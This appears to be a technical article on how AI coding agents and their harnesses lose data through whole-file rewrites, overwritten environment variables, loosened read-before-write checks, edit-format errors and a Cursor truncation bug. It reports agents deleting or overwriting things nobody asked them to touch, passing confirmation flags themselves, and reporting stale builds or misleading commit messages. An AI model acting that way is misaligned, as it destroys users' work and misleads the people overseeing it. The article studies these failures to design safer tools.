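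Agents may have caused some of these losses without anyone tracing them. In *Production .env Variables replaced with those of Dev Staging*, deadliftsandprofits asked how development settings had ended up in a live service, and Railway's support bot replied that the change log goes back only 48 hours on the user's plan. By the time someone notices a wrong setting, the record of who or what changed it may be gone. Alternatively, agents may rarely make this mistake because they mostly use commands that merge.

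### Marking masks, merging by default and listing deletions

A clearer mask would probably have prevented the Netlify deletion. Autosana, a software-testing service, returns secrets as `***` and rejects empty values, because a program couldn't distinguish them from unset ones. An agent that sees `***` has much less reason to think a variable is unused.

However, a visible mask can end up in the saved settings, like the placeholder token that disconnected the Telegram bots. This happened to users of Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, whose cloud agents received `[REDACTED]` in place of protected values in files. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a user complained that the agents were changing unrelated lines. Someone replied that the model probably wrote back the text it had received, and a later reply reported a fix. A service can guard against this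 by rejecting its own mask as a new value, or by omitting the value from the listing and indicating separately that one exists.

Merging by default would have preserved the eight variables in the checkout example, and it works even when nobody is paying attention. Netlify merges when someone imports a file of variables, and deletes the others only if the operator adds `--replace-existing`. But old variables pile up until someone removes them, so some scripts replace the set on purpose. Laravel's *Delete environment variables* documents a tidier way to remove them, in which the caller must name each variable and the service deletes none of them if any name doesn't exist.

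Merging updates into the existing set would not have stopped Jarvis, which named the variables it deleted, or the Railway agent, which overwrote specific credentials. A person who saw the names beforehand might have stopped both. Names are usually not secret, so a service can show them even when it hides every value. Seeing `POLAR_ACCESS_TOKEN` on a list of deletions would alarm most developers who take payments through Polar.

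LeanMCP's *Environment Variables* describes a tool for Lambda that comes close to this. It merges by default. In replace mode, it prints the current and new names, gives the number of variables it will delete, and defaults to "no". The user still has to compare the two lists to see which variables will be deleted. That is easy with the four in LeanMCP's example but harder with 34, so the tool should print the deleted names separately.

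An agent can often answer such a prompt itself. Railway's configuration tool requires an extra option, `--confirm-destructive`, to make destructive changes in an agent's session. As with OpenClaw's `replacePaths`, the agent can add the option without understanding what the change will remove. The check is much stronger if only a person can confirm the change.

Of these measures, merging by default should come first, because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or a person's attention. Deletions by name should then require a person's approval, at least on live services. Keeping secrets in a separate store, as both AWS and Google Cloud recommend, makes recovery easier when those checks fail. If a variable contains only a reference to the stored key, deleting the variable leaves the key intact, and the operator can restore the reference without asking the payment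 company for a new key.

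## Claude Code: the rule that a file must be read before it is changed

An agent's harness can usually open a file on disk in full and record what it passes to the model, whereas a hosting service may withhold its secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such a record to enforce a read-before-write rule, which blocks changes to files the agent hasn't read. Anthropic loosened the rule several times in 2026. For newer models, most of the protection now comes from checking the text that an edit replaces. This works well for targeted edits, but a whole-file rewrite has no such text to check.

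### How much one read returns

Claude Code gives its model, Claude, separate tools for reading and changing files. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Read returns a file's content with line numbers, Edit replaces one piece of text with another, and Write creates a file or replaces everything in an existing one, without appending or merging. Claude can also run shell commands through a tool called Bash.

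One call to Read returns at most 25,000 tokens by default, according to Anthropic. If Claude asks for a whole file that exceeds this limit, it gets the first page and a `PARTIAL view` notice. The notice includes the amount Claude has received and instructions for reading more with `offset` (the starting line) and `limit` (the number of lines). If the file is larger than 256 KB, Read returns only an error, with instructions to request a portion or search for specific text.

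The 2,600 firewall rules in the worked example come to about 135,000 characters, well under 256 KB. But if each rule takes 25 tokens, the file has 65,000 tokens. Claude would then see only about the first 1,000 rules and miss the existing monitoring rules, which are around line 1,200.

Until May 2026, Read returned an error when asked for a whole file over the token limit. Matins (2026), a digest of software changes, reported that such reads now return a truncated first page, and claudekit lists the change under version 2.1.145. The error interrupted work that relied on reading whole files, but no agent could mistake it for the file. A first page looks much like a complete file, so a model that overlooks the truncation notice could mistake it for one.

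Other agents set different limits but have the same problem with long files. Pi, another coding agent, stops at 2,000 lines or 50 KB, whichever comes first, and never cuts a line in half. It would reach 50 KB just before line 1,000 of the firewall file, about where Claude Code stops. OpenDev would read to line 2,000. Pi's notice gives the lines shown, the total number of lines and the offset to continue from. This seems the best kind of notice because the agent can see at once how much is missing.

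Since October, Claude has also been able to set the `allow_large` option, which reads a long text file in one call. The harness then limits the read to the space left in the context window. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has a window of a million tokens, so all 2,600 rules would fill 6.5% of it. An agent can therefore usually read a file this size in full, and partial reads mostly result from the default settings.

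### Three checks on an edit

An edit normally has to pass three checks. Claude must have read the file in the current conversation, and a read that ended with a `PARTIAL view` notice doesn't count. The text to replace must appear in the file exactly as Claude supplies it, including every space. It must also appear only once, unless Claude sets `replace_all` to change every occurrence.

In the worked example, the old text is the rule on line 1,200. If Claude gets one digit of the port wrong, the harness finds no match and changes nothing. If the file contains the same rule twice, Claude has to include a neighbouring line to show which one it means.

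With `replace_all`, Claude can change lines it has never seen. Suppose the company moves its monitoring software from 10.0.8.15 to 10.0.8.16, and Claude replaces the address throughout the file. If line 2,400 blocks the old address, as in the worked example, the edit unblocks that address and blocks the new one. Requiring an exact match doesn't prevent this, because the old address does appear on that line.

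Claude Code also applies the user's permission rules before any of these checks. If a user has denied Claude permission to read a file, the harness also blocks Claude from editing or overwriting it. Anthropic explains that editing and overwriting both change content that Claude has to be able to read back. This is a sensible way to protect a file of passwords. Netlify's interface, by contrast, hid the values of secret variables from the agent but still let it delete them.

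### Why Anthropic relaxed the rule for edits

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models still have to read a file before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't require the user's permission. Version 2.1.208 introduced this exception, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates that version to 13 July.

The looser rule now covers most current models. Even the small models have been updated, with Haiku 5.5 becoming the default Haiku model on Anthropic's own service in October, according to the company's release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

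*Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an independent analysis of an earlier version, explains that the strict rule was meant to prevent edits based on outdated copies. A model sometimes edits a file using contents from earlier in the conversation, without rereading the file in case someone has changed it since.

The exact match handles much of this on its own. If the model tries to replace a line that no longer exists, the edit fails and the file stays unchanged. Anthropic makes this argument about files that have changed since Claude read them: "Matching against the file's current content keeps this safe." The same reasoning applies to files Claude has never opened. Claude may know a line from an error message or because the user pasted it into the chat, and if that line occurs only once, the harness can replace it without changing anything else.

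This is a good argument that the edit will preserve the rest of the firewall file, since the other rules stay in place whether or not Claude has read them. It is a weaker argument that the edit will be correct, because Claude could still add a rule that overrides a block further down. But the strict rule didn't guarantee a correct edit either, since an agent could satisfy it by reading part of the file without ever looking at the relevant lines.

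The permission condition is probably meant to protect privacy. Without it, Claude could submit guesses about a file it wasn't allowed to open and learn from each success or failure what the file contained.

### Files that change after Claude reads them

In the earlier example of a lost update, a colleague adds a rule at 10:05, between Claude's read at 10:00 and its edit at 10:10. Before July, Claude Code would have refused the edit because the file had changed, and Claude would have had to read the file again and resubmit the edit.

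The independent analysis describes two checks in the older version. The first ran before the user was asked to approve the edit. It compared the file's modification time with the time of Claude's last read, so that the user didn't have to review an edit that would fail anyway. The second ran after the user approved, immediately before the harness saved the file, because the file could change during the several minutes a user might take to answer.

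Antivirus programs and services such as Dropbox can update a file's modification time without changing its text. If Claude had read the whole file, the harness could compare the contents and ignore the new time if the text was the same. After a partial read, the harness had no complete copy to compare, so it treated the file as changed.

Newer versions allow the 10:10 edit if the old text still matches exactly and in only one place, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking for permission. The harness makes the replacement in the current file, so the colleague's rule is preserved. The result of the edit includes a notice that the file contains other changes, so Claude can reread the file before making edits that depend on the surrounding text.

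This message arrives too late to prevent the first edit. If the colleague's 10:05 rule blocked the monitoring machine, Claude has already added a rule that may override it. An agent that then rereads the file can still correct the mistake before anyone loads the rules, so a team should save and deploy in separate steps.

Claude Code may also warn the model before it submits an edit. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, version 2.1.124 added a reminder that a file has changed and that Claude should reread it if it needs the current content. The reminder appears when a user or a formatting program changes a file but the harness has no room left to show the difference. Before that version, the model could miss a change because several other files had changed at the same time.

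### Overwriting a whole file

Anthropic extended the exception to the Write tool a month after introducing it for Edit. A newer model can now overwrite an existing file that it hasn't read in the session, under the same two conditions about permission and the Read tool. Anthropic (2026) says in its summary for 10–14 August that the change matches the Edit tool's rules.

The safety argument for Edit doesn't apply to Write, because a Write call contains only the new text and the harness has nothing to match against the old file. If Claude overwrites the firewall rules with a file containing one rule, the call is still valid. The earlier requirement to read the file first was the main safeguard against this, and it no longer applies to newer models.

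Write is stricter in one respect. If Claude has received a file with a `PARTIAL view` notice, every model has to complete a proper read before overwriting it. Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results, also require a read on every model. Anthropic's documentation leads to these results for an ordinary text file that Claude may read freely:

| What Claude has seen | Edit, older models | Edit, newer models | Write, older models | Write, newer models |
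|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | refused | allowed | refused | allowed |
| First page, with a `PARTIAL view` notice | refused | allowed | refused | refused |
| A few lines, through `head` or `grep` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The whole file | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A newer model can overwrite a file it has never opened but not one it has partly read. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but a reasonable explanation is that overwriting a partly read file is more dangerous. An agent that hasn't opened a file probably means to replace it entirely, for instance with a newly generated report. An agent that has seen only the first page is more likely to be making a small change, and so to write back that page as if it were the whole file.

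In the firewall example, the refusal would work. Claude receives the first 1,000 rules, adds one and tries to write 1,001 lines. The harness blocks the write, so the other 1,600 rules stay in the file.

Anthropic also notes that Claude uses Edit for partial changes to existing files. This habit probably prevents more damage than the check does, because an agent that never rewrites a file can't leave part of it out. But the harness doesn't enforce this habit.

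### A few lines can count as a read

The third row of the table shows the main gap in the rule. Claude often views files with shell commands, and requiring a separate Read would be wasteful. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic began to count a file as read if Claude had viewed it with `cat`, which prints a whole file, or `sed -n`, which can print a range of lines. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) reports the addition of `grep` and two related commands, which print only the lines that match a search. The current list also includes `head` and `tail`, which print the beginning and end of a file.

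These commands count for both Edit and Write. The command must name a single file, print at least some of its text, and not pipe its output to another command. A search that finds nothing doesn't count. The harness checks the form of the command, which is a poor measure of how much of the file Claude has seen. For example, `head -20 firewall.rules` counts as reading the file, while `cat firewall.rules | head -20` doesn't, although both show Claude the same twenty lines.

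For Edit this hardly matters, since the old text still has to match. For Write it can undo the protection against partial reads. Suppose Claude reads the firewall file, gets the first 1,000 rules and a notice, and searches for the monitoring rules with this command:

```
grep 9100 firewall.rules
```

This is a sensible next step, close to what the harness recommends for files too large to read, and it prints perhaps six lines. According to Anthropic's documentation, viewing a file this way also satisfies Write's requirement that the file be read first. If the harness applies that literally, Claude can overwrite all 2,600 rules after seeing about 1,000 of them, without having tried to bypass any safeguard.

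Running `cat` on a long file has a similar problem. By default, Claude Code passes on up to about 30,000 characters of a successful command's output. If the output is longer, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives Claude the path and a short preview from the beginning. The firewall file is more than four times that limit, so `cat firewall.rules` would show Claude only a preview. Anthropic lists no exception for this case, so the command apparently still counts as a read.

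It is less clear whether reading a range of lines with the Read tool satisfies the rule. The independent analysis found that the older Edit tool refused to edit a file if Claude had read it with `offset` or `limit`, because the text being replaced might occur elsewhere or depend on code Claude hadn't seen. Anthropic's current documentation excludes only reads that ended with a `PARTIAL view` notice. A request for lines 1,190 to 1,210 returns all of those lines, so it seems to count. That would be enough for an edit to line 1,200 but a poor basis for replacing the whole file.

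Claude can also avoid the rule by changing a file through the shell. It can edit the file in place with `sed -i`, or delete it and recreate it with Write, which doesn't require a read for new files. Anthropic describes the second method for files in text encodings that its tools won't edit. Since October, Claude Code has treated `sed -i` as an ordinary shell command instead of showing a simulated edit, and `/rewind`, which undoes Claude's changes, no longer restores files changed this way. Shell commands still go through permission checks, but by default a classifier now decides most of them, so a person may not see the change before it is made.

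### When the content is gone but the record remains

Claude Code, like Codex, compacts long conversations into a summary. Even if Claude has read a whole file, the context window may no longer contain the file's content after compaction, while the harness still has a record that Claude read it.

Claude Code's record of the files it has read is separate from the model's context. In July, Anthropic limited the harness's cache of files read for editing to 16 MB. The cache had previously held up to 1,000 full files in memory. Compacting the conversation shortens what the model receives but doesn't necessarily change this cache.

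An earlier fault shows why it is useful for the harness to keep the record. gentic.news' *Claude Code v2.1.86 Fixes /compact Failures, Adds Context Usage Tracking* reports that edits could fail after compaction had removed the original read from the context. Version 2.1.86 fixed this, apparently by restoring the harness's record of the file's state. The fix made long sessions more reliable, but it also means that passing the read check doesn't prove that the model still has the text in its context.

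Suppose Claude reads a 400-line proxy configuration in full at the start of a session. Three hours later, the session summary includes only that the file sets a 30-second timeout and forwards requests to four servers. The user asks for a longer timeout. If Claude made an Edit call with a misremembered line, the call would fail and Claude would have to reread the file. A Write call would be allowed, even on an older model if the record of the first read had survived, and Claude would have to reconstruct some 400 lines from one sentence. Bui's experience with OpenDev suggests that agents do attempt such reconstructions.

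Compaction can also happen while the user is away. Since October, Claude Code has compacted terminal conversations of 200,000 tokens or more after about 54 minutes without activity. It does this shortly before the stored copy of the conversation expires on Anthropic's servers, because reprocessing the whole conversation after that would be expensive. An engineer who returns after an hour may therefore be talking to an agent that no longer has the configuration they were discussing. Claude Code shows a notice after an idle compaction, and users can turn the feature off.

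Anthropic has fixed at least one bug in which Claude could overwrite a teammate's newer edit after someone resumed a compacted session. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists the fix, which applies to updates to artifacts, the web pages that Claude publishes for users. The bug involved a different tool from Write, but it is good evidence that an agent's record of what it has seen can go wrong when a harness compacts and reloads a conversation.

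Rereading the file solves the problem, and a change in November made rereading more dependable. Before then, if Claude reread a file that hadn't changed, Read returned only a short message saying so. This saved tokens while the first copy was still in the context, but after compaction it could have left Claude without a copy. Read now returns the content every time. Anthropic doesn't say why it removed the message or whether Claude was ever left without a copy.

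### What a full read costs

There is a serious case against making agents read more. Every line an agent reads uses tokens that the user pays for and adds to context rot. A strict read-before-write rule also adds a step to edits that would have succeeded anyway. One developer considered both the read limits and this rule obstacles, and removed them in a project called fettle.

This argument is mostly convincing for targeted edits. An agent changing line 1,200 gains little from reading the other 2,599 lines, except the few that might conflict with the change. A search for the machine's address would find those few with far less reading, and the exact match protects the rest of the file.

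The cost argument is much weaker for whole-file rewrites, because the model has to write out the entire file anyway. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, so reading the 65,000-token firewall file once costs about $0.52 and writing it out again costs $2.60. A full read therefore adds only a fifth to the price of the rewrite. Keeping the file in the context adds about 1.3 cents to each later call, at Anthropic's lower price for stored text. To save tokens, an agent should use Edit, which needs well under a cent's worth of new text for this change.

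The rule for Write could be stricter without slowing down edits. The harness has a record of the lines it has sent to Claude, and it can compare the old and new files in ordinary code, without using tokens. It could reject any Write that removes lines Claude never received, unless Claude states that it means to replace the whole file. OpenClaw's check on shrinking lists makes a similar comparison. In the firewall example, the harness would find 1,600 such lines and reject the Write, whether Claude had last used Read, `head` or `grep`. To cover compaction too, the harness would have to remove lines from its record whenever it replaced them with a summary.

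## Cursor: a replaced Makefile and a targeted edit that cut a file short

A targeted edit preserves the rest of a file only if the editing tool works on the complete file. In mid-2026, users of the code editor Cursor reported two different losses. In one, an agent replaced a whole file when it should have added a few lines. In the other, an agent made a correct one-line edit, but Cursor's editing tool deleted a third of the file while saving it.

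### A Makefile reduced to its newest commands

A Makefile is a list of named shortcuts, called targets, for longer commands. A developer can type `make test` to run a project's tests without remembering the full command, and many teams keep their deployment commands there too.

HEMgreen (2026) reports in *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it* that a Cursor agent cut a Makefile from about 110 lines to about 31 on 15 June 2026. The project was adding scripts for database migrations, which change how a database is organised, and the Makefile needed targets for them. The agent replaced the whole file with a version that had only the new targets. HEMgreen lists 16 older targets that disappeared, including those that started the development server, ran the tests and controlled a local Redis database, as well as `deploy`, which merged finished work into the production branch.

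In its commit message, the agent wrote that it had "streamlined" the migration commands and "removed deprecated commands". HEMgreen had not asked it to remove anything, and the old targets still worked when the agent deleted them. The commit covered about 62 files and included a lot of unrelated feature work, so a reviewer could easily miss one shortened Makefile. The damage was fairly mild, because developers could still type the full commands and the project's history still had the old file, but someone had to restore it and merge in the new targets by hand.

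The report doesn't show what the agent had read. HEMgreen writes that in such cases the agent either doesn't read the file first or misunderstands it. HEMgreen wasn't sure which of two models had done the work. Cursor's staff asked for a request ID from another occurrence of the problem, with privacy mode turned off. HEMgreen declined, objecting that this made bugs harder to report.

A file of 110 lines is far below the usual read limits, so a single read would have returned all of it. The word "deprecated" also suggests that the agent had seen at least some of the old targets, although a model can write such a phrase without looking. The agent therefore probably rewrote a file it could see, in which case a read-before-write rule would not have prevented the loss. The user erdem_inaga made a similar complaint about Google's Antigravity, another editor with agents, in *Agent deletes existing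 code while making small edits*. The cause of that problem is also unknown.

### One change in four formats

Whether an agent can lose text this way depends largely on the format in which it writes its changes. Take a small configuration file for a web service:

```
[server]
port = 8080
timeout = 30

[database]
host = db1.internal
timeout = 30
```

An engineer asks for a database timeout of 60 seconds. In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes everything again with one digit changed:

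```
[server]
port = 8080
timeout = 30

[database]
host = db1.internal
timeout = 60
```

With exact search and replace, the model supplies the old text and the new. It has to include the `host` line, because `timeout = 30` alone occurs twice:

```
Old text:
host = db1.internal
timeout = 30

New text:
host = db1.internal
timeout = 60
```

The version-control program Git displays changes as a unified diff, a format that the older program `patch` can apply. A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and the other lines are context that helps `patch` find where the change belongs. The header gives the position and length of the section, here three lines starting at line 5 in both the old and new files.

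```
@@ -5,3 +5,3 @@
 [database]
 host = db1.internal
-timeout = 30
+timeout = 60
```

Codex sends a related format to a tool called `apply_patch`:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: app.conf
@@ [database]
 host = db1.internal
-timeout = 30
+timeout = 60
*** End Patch
```

This format has no line numbers. In its GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI tells the model to include three lines of context on each side of a change. If those lines occur in several places, the model adds a line starting with `@@` to name the class or function that contains the change. In the example, the section heading identifies the location instead.

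Harnesses offer different edit formats. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found exact string replacement in 5 of 13 coding agents, while two others, Gemini CLI and Cline, combined a whole-file tool with a search-and-replace tool. Some harnesses choose the format by model. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode gives GPT models a Codex-style patch tool instead of string replacement.

### How each format fails

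Whole-file rewrites typically fail by omitting text, as happened with the Makefile. *Xcode Intelligence Chat Agent Changes Overwrite Entire File*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an extreme case. The user had turned on automatic changes, and the chat agent in the Xcode editor overwrote a whole source file with only the fragment it was editing. A harness would do this if it treated a fragment as a complete file.

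When exact search and replace fails, it is usually because it finds no match, for example when the model writes `timeout=30` but the file has `timeout = 30`. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) counted these errors, along with ambiguous matches, on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 averaged 0.85 per task and GPT-5-mini averaged 1.13. The agent has to retry after each one, but it does receive an error message.

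*CODESTRUCT* also tested a tool that let the model name a function or class instead of quoting its text. Errors fell to 0.10 per task for GPT-5 and 0.25 for GPT-5-mini, but rose by a fifth for the weaker GPT-5-nano. The same approach suits configuration files, because a tool can set `database.timeout` by name without matching any text.

When an edit's old text has no exact match in the file, some harnesses accept similar text, which can put the edit in the wrong place. Bui lists nine matching methods that OpenDev tries in turn. One looks for the first and last lines of the old text and, if several blocks qualify, requires a similarity of only 0.3 in the lines between. Blocks in a configuration file often begin and end with the same lines and differ only in the middle, where the server's name is.

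Line numbers are even riskier. Suppose a tool is told to replace line 7 with `timeout = 60`, but a colleague has just added a comment at the top of the file, so line 7 is now the `host` line. The edit deletes the database's address and leaves two consecutive timeouts, 60 and 30. *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, by manteins, describes a real misplaced edit in Antigravity. The agent asked to change lines 264 to 275 of a long Japanese document, but the tool changed text near line 98 and deleted an unrelated section. In another case, the tool damaged a file and reported success. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the problem.

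A unified diff contains line numbers and context, so `patch` can look nearby when the numbers are wrong. It can also ignore some context lines that don't match, and may then apply the patch to a similar block further down. Codex's format avoids wrong line numbers, but a model that hasn't learned the format often produces patches that the tool can't apply. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) reports a test in which 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed.

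A set of patches can also succeed only in part. If one patch moves a database to a new port and another opens that port in the firewall, the service can't reach its data when only the first is applied. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* advises developers to decide in advance whether one failure should undo the whole set, and for linked configuration files it almost always should.

### Placeholder comments saved as text

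Models sometimes shorten their output with a comment that stands for text they haven't repeated. In the example, a model might write this as the new file:

```
[server]
# ... server settings unchanged ...

[database]
host = db1.internal
timeout = 60
```

A person would understand the comment at once, but a harness that treats the output as a complete file saves the comment literally and deletes the port and the server's timeout. Programs that read this kind of file ignore lines starting with `#`, so the service may well start on its default port. A JSON file would be safer because standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so the program would fail to load it.

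*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit "lazy coding" and points out that such placeholders are too imprecise for a program to apply. Aider, an open-source coding agent, had already reported in December 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo was much less lazy with unified diffs than with search and replace. _can1357 cites a rise from 26% to 59% in Aider's benchmark from changing only the format.

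Cursor instead trained a separate 70-billion-parameter model to merge a draft into the file. A placeholder in the draft does no harm if this model replaces it with the original text. But the model has to reproduce everything the draft left out, so it can make the same copying errors as any whole-file rewrite.

Search and replace limits the damage a placeholder can do. A placeholder in the old text produces no match, and one in the new text can only destroy lines the model quoted as old text. A harness can also reject new text containing phrases such as "rest unchanged" or "existing code" if the old file doesn't contain them. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a model can word a placeholder in many ways, so the harness also needs to check what the edit removed.

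### Experiments that compare the formats

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a study from the programming-tools maker JetBrains, tested only how well models can write each format. It used 1,000 real changes in five programming languages, from files of roughly 40 to 1,000 lines. The model was given both the old and the new version and asked for the difference in a given format, so it didn't have to work out what to change. A program then applied the answer, ignoring line numbers where it could, and compared the result with the real new version.

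| Model | Exact result, unified diff | Exact result, search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search and replace clearly worked best for every model except the smallest. Training also mattered a lot. When the prompt didn't describe the unified diff format, GPT-4.1 used OpenAI's own patch format in more than half its answers, and only 36% of its answers could be applied, compared with 79% when the prompt described unified diffs. These models are now old, and none could retry after an error as an agent can.

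In February 2026, _can1357, a security researcher, tested complete agents by putting small faults into files from the React codebase, such as a removed check or a flipped condition, and having 16 models repair them. The test used 180 tasks, three attempts at each, and three editing tools. The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline, a format _can1357 had designed.

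With hashline, the read tool puts a short code computed from the content next to each line, and the model identifies the lines to change by number and code. If a line has changed since the read, its code no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit. This works as a read-before-write rule for single lines, because a model that hasn't seen a line is unlikely to guess its code. It protects ranges less well because, as _can1357 describes the format, a model gives only the first and last lines of a range. An agent that found those two lines through a search could delete hundreds of unseen lines between them.

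Hashline's advantage didn't hold up well in *Hashline vs Replace*, where nwyin ran three models on 20 tasks in each of three languages. With hashline, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 95% to 70% in Python and from 95% to 90% in Rust, but rose from 80% to 85% in TypeScript. Each task is worth five percentage points, so only the Python change looks like more than noise. Scores mostly differed more between models than between formats.

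nwyin also looked at 20 failed search-and-replace edits. About 11 quoted text that didn't exist in the file, about 8 included line numbers that the read tool had added, and only one had a whitespace error that looser matching might have fixed. This is a good reason to refuse a failed match rather than look for something similar, because a model that quotes text the file doesn't contain probably has a wrong picture of the file.

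Some evidence favours whole-file rewrites. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, separately on each edit format and tested it on five sets of mostly short programs. It solved 57.1% of tasks by rewriting the whole file, 54.4% with diffs located by their content, and between 14.1% and 37.7% with diffs located by line number. A format that replaced whole functions scored 57.3%, and letting the model choose between diffs and full rewrites cut the cost of long edits by over 30%. Whole-file rewriting is a reasonable choice for a short program with good tests, but configuration files seldom have tests that would detect a missing rule.

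For infrastructure, how often an edit goes wrong without an error matters more. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi defined the correct result of each edit in advance, then changed the indentation or shifted some lines, as might happen between an agent's read and its edit. The main test used no model and covered only the programs that apply edits.

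| How the tool finds the place | Applied correctly after the shift | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring whitespace differences | 57.1% | 0% |
| Similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In most of the remaining cases the tool rejected the edit. Matching similar text scored 97.7%, but when an edit changed more than one place, 39.3% of the results were wrong with no error reported. Exact matching was safe only because the tool rejected ambiguous matches. When Althoubi had it use the first match instead, 2.0% of edits went wrong.

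Althoubi's own tool accepts similar text only if the match is very close and clearly better than the second-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the shifted single edits. This trade-off is easy to accept for a firewall or deployment file, because a refused edit requires one more read, while a silent error can cause an outage.

### One renamed camera and 149,000 missing lines

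All of this assumes that the editing tool has the complete file. In Cursor it sometimes didn't, as Raghav (2026) showed in *Agent StrReplace truncates files > 8 MiB (silent data loss)*. The file was a scene from Unity, a program for making games. It stored the scene's objects and their settings as 452,917 lines of text, about 12.0 MB in total. Raghav asked the agent to rename `Main Camera` to `Main Camera_CURSOR_TEST`, a one-line change that adds 12 bytes.

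The agent used StrReplace, Cursor's search-and-replace tool, which reported success. But the file was now 8,388,620 bytes long and ended mid-word, with `m_LocalPosition` cut to `m_LocalPositio`. Git showed 2 lines added and 149,334 deleted. The two additions were presumably the renamed line and the truncated last line.

The file's final size, 8,388,620 bytes, shows that it was cut off at 8 mebibytes. Eight mebibytes are 8 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 8,388,608 bytes, and the edit added 12. Raghav also made the same change with the shell command `sed`, which altered only one line.

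A member of Cursor's staff confirmed the explanation within minutes. StrReplace loaded only the first 8 MiB of the file into memory, made the replacement, and wrote the result over the original without checking whether it had loaded the whole file. Cursor's other editing tools had the same fault.

So the harness, not the model, read only part of the file. The model had quoted the old text correctly and had no part in producing the other 452,916 lines. Even if it had read the whole scene, the tool would have cut it in the same place. Few configuration files are this long. A file would need more than 160,000 rules of the length in the firewall example, though a generated list of blocked addresses can have that many entries.

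Cursor's review bar had earlier shown about 303,000 lines added and 452,000 deleted, a clear sign of trouble, but the editor became unstable and crashed. An older version had failed more safely. In September 2025, according to the forum report *Cannot edit big files*, a one-line edit to a file of several megabytes stopped with the error "maximum call stack size exceeded". That message doesn't help anyone fix the problem, but it also doesn't lead the agent to believe that the edit worked.

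Raghav reported the fault in version 3.12.30, built on 21 July 2026. Cursor's staff suggested using `sed` or `perl` for large files, or listing them in `.cursorignore` to keep the agent away from them. When they later tested version 3.23.13 with a 14 MiB file, the tool still deleted 173,000 of the file's 400,000 lines and reported success.

Version 3.24 fixed it. The editing tools now reject files over 8 MiB with a clear error and leave them unchanged, and the agent makes the change through the shell instead. Rejecting an edit is much simpler than supporting large files, so Cursor could probably have released the size check sooner.

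### A script that emptied files before reading them

Moving an edit to the shell avoids the faulty tool but introduces other risks, because the agent then writes its own editing program. During a firmware project in Antigravity, the agent ran a Python command equivalent to this one on about 54 files, according to _Z11, in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*:

```
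open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python evaluates `open(path, "w")` first, which immediately empties the file, even though the code appears to read the file before writing to it. The code then reads the same file, gets an empty string, transforms it and saves the result. Many of the files ended up with a single newline character, and Git showed about 6,000 deleted lines.

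The agent reported a successful build, but it had run the build before this command, so the result no longer applied to the files on disk. A harness could prevent this by marking a build or test result as out of date whenever a file changes afterwards. The user then tried Antigravity's Undo, which did nothing and gave no error. Restoring the files from Git brought them back but lost all the work since the last commit. Google's staff couldn't reproduce this either.

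A read-before-write rule would not have helped here. Even if the agent had read all 54 files beforehand, they would still have been empty when the script read them.

### Comparing the file before and after

All these losses show up if the harness compares the old file with the new one before saving. For a targeted edit the comparison can be exact. If the old text has *s* bytes, the new text has *r* bytes and the tool replaces *k* occurrences, the file's size should change by

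*k* × (*r* − *s*)

For the Unity scene, the expected change is 1 × 12 bytes, so a file of about 12.0 million bytes should have stayed about that size. The tool was about to save 8.4 million. The check has to take the old size from the disk. If it had used the length of the text in memory, the expected size would have been 8,388,608 + 12 bytes, which matches the truncated file, and the check would have passed. A stricter check also confirms that the text before and after the replacement matches the file on disk.

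A whole-file rewrite has no such formula, since any line may legitimately change. A limit on deleted lines is the practical substitute. In *PatchWrite*, a tool for revising scientific papers, Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, lets one edit replace at most 40 lines. For configuration files, the losses described so far suggest that a harness needs two limits:

| Loss | Lines before | Lines deleted | Share |
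|---|---|---|---|
| Makefile | about 110 | at least 79 | 72% |
| Unity scene | 452,917 | 149,334 | 33% |
| Firewall example | 2,600 | 600 | 23% |
| OpenClaw phone list | 12 | 7 | 58% |

A limit of 100 deleted lines would miss the Makefile and the phone list, while a limit of half the file would miss the scene and the firewall. A rule that holds back any change deleting more than 50 lines or more than a fifth of a file would catch all four. The harness has to apply the rule to each file separately, because in a commit of 62 files, new code elsewhere can easily outweigh 79 lost lines in the total.

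Such a rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a planned clean-up, though it may not do so very often in ordinary bug fixing. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) compared models' successful repairs with those of human developers and found that the models tended to delete too little, leaving in place 28% to 35% of the code that the developers had deleted. This result may not apply to the Makefile agent, which was asked to extend a file rather than repair one.

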